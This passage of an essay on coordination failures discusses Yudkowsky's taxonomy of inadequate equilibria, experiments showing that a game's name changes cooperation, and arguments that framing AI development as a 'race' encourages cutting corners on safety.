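One reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that he calls boosting technology far more actionable than increasing coordination, but also counts companies and constitutions as technologies, so the comparison makes little sense. The same reader argued that coordination comes first because it determines which technologies people pay for and build. This is a good reason to give coordination special attention, but it doesn't show that all coordination failures have one cause.

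Another reader suggested breaking Mot up into smaller gods that people could kill one at a time. The god of smallpox, for example, is already practically dead. Splitting up Moloch in the same way would help with two other dangers of the name. People may choose the wrong remedy, since one that suits one mechanism often works poorly on another. They may also become fatalistic, since nobody can negotiate with a god. Alexander's one hope is a superintelligent machine, and Dasdan offers a diagnosis but doubts that any solution is feasible. Yet Ostrom's villagers and the halibut fleet did solve their problems, and as the title *Moloch Hasn't Won* suggests, the world still contains plenty that competition should have destroyed. If Demski is right that most of these traps are stag hunts, fatalism could even be self-fulfilling, because people who expect the others to defect will defect too.

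### Keeping the name and sorting the causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) shows that one can use the name without assuming a single cause. Its discussion of "Moloch's toolbox" sorts the failures of institutions into three groups:

- The people who make a decision would gain little by making a better one.
- The people who need some information can't tell whom to believe.
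- Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium that nobody can leave alone.

His main example is babies who can't digest food. American hospitals fed them through a vein with a formula that got its fat from soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Scientists had little reason to run a larger study, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than confirmations. People who heard a warning couldn't easily tell it from the false alarms. And a scientist who was the only one to adopt better statistical methods would struggle to publish in the journals that universities look at when hiring. These problems call for different changes: credit for confirming results, sources that the public can trust, and a joint switch by journals.

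Yudkowsky traces the babies' deaths to the American voting system. He was too pessimistic about how much had to change before a treatment could be approved. The Food and Drug Administration approved a fish-oil product for these babies in 2018, even though Americans still vote in much the same way.

His groups don't include selection or population growth, and he admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that someone who sees the same thing everywhere might as well be blind. He adds that people can usually find out a system is broken without any theory, for example by listening to friends who have to deal with it.

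### One game with two names

A name alone can change behaviour. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was called the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others (in Hebrew for the pilots). According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, the American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when it was called the Community Game.

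People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. A blog summary, *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), reports that they also underestimated the effect of the game's name, expecting it to change cooperation by 15 to 20 percentage points when the difference in the first round was 30 to 40 points or more.

Later experiments found smaller effects on average. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists four prisoner's dilemma experiments that compared a "community" name with a financial one and reported the difference in cooperation:

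- Liberman and colleagues found 34.6 points more cooperation under the community name, with 48 people.
- Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found 18.5 points more, with 448 people.
- Columbus and colleagues (2020) found 10.7 points more, with 204 people.
- De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) found 8.9 points less, with 52 people.

Weighting the experiments by size gives an average of about 16 points, which is still a large effect for one word but less than half the original figure.

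Names seem to matter less in larger groups. In a new experiment, also reported in the 2023 paper, 188 people played a public goods game in groups of four. In a single round, the name made no clear difference. Over ten rounds with changing partners, people contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), however, found significantly higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a game where some players moved first.

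A failed replication of a related experiment is another reason for caution. In 2003 Aaron Kay and Lee Ross had 56 people do a word task before considering a prisoner's dilemma, and those who had seen cooperative words were more willing to cooperate than those who had seen competitive ones. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeated this with 346 Argentine students and found no effect. They varied the words in the task, not the game's name, so their result doesn't refute Liberman and colleagues, but it shows how unreliable a small study of this kind can be.

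The best explanation is that a name changes what players expect of each other. In the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of them controlled her own move. If the word "community" just made people kinder, it should have had an effect in those cases too. The reversed result also fits this explanation, because the difference disappeared once the researchers took players' beliefs into account.

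None of these experiments used the word "Moloch", which could make people either less or more likely to cooperate. Someone who hears that Moloch rules an industry may expect everyone in it to defect, as in the Wall Street Game. But people could also take the word to mean that their colleagues hate the system as much as they do, which would help in a stag hunt. The word can't have either effect on people who don't recognise it, or on the cells in a tumour.

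### Calling AI development a race

The word "race" reaches many more people than "Moloch" does. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn that talk of a race, and not only an actual race, can encourage cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration instead.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. The American build-up continued even after American intelligence estimated in September 1961 that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had.

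*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the idea of an AI race to resist regulation. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This shows how politicians use the word "race", but not that it changed anyone's mind, since a senator who dislikes regulation could find another argument. Researchers may also treat AI development as a race out of habit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that most models of AI development assume a race that one winner dominates, although several systems could coexist and companies could share safety tests.

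The online race run by Fernández Domingos and Han compared groups that faced different risks of losing everything, so it did not test the effect of the word "race" itself. A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and call the game a race for some players and a joint project for others. If the name affects choices by changing what players expect others to do, the effect should be larger in the group with a 60% maximum risk than in the group with a 10% risk. At 60%, consistent players are in a stag hunt, so their best choice depends on what they expect others to do. At 10%, they do better by choosing Unsafe whatever they expect.
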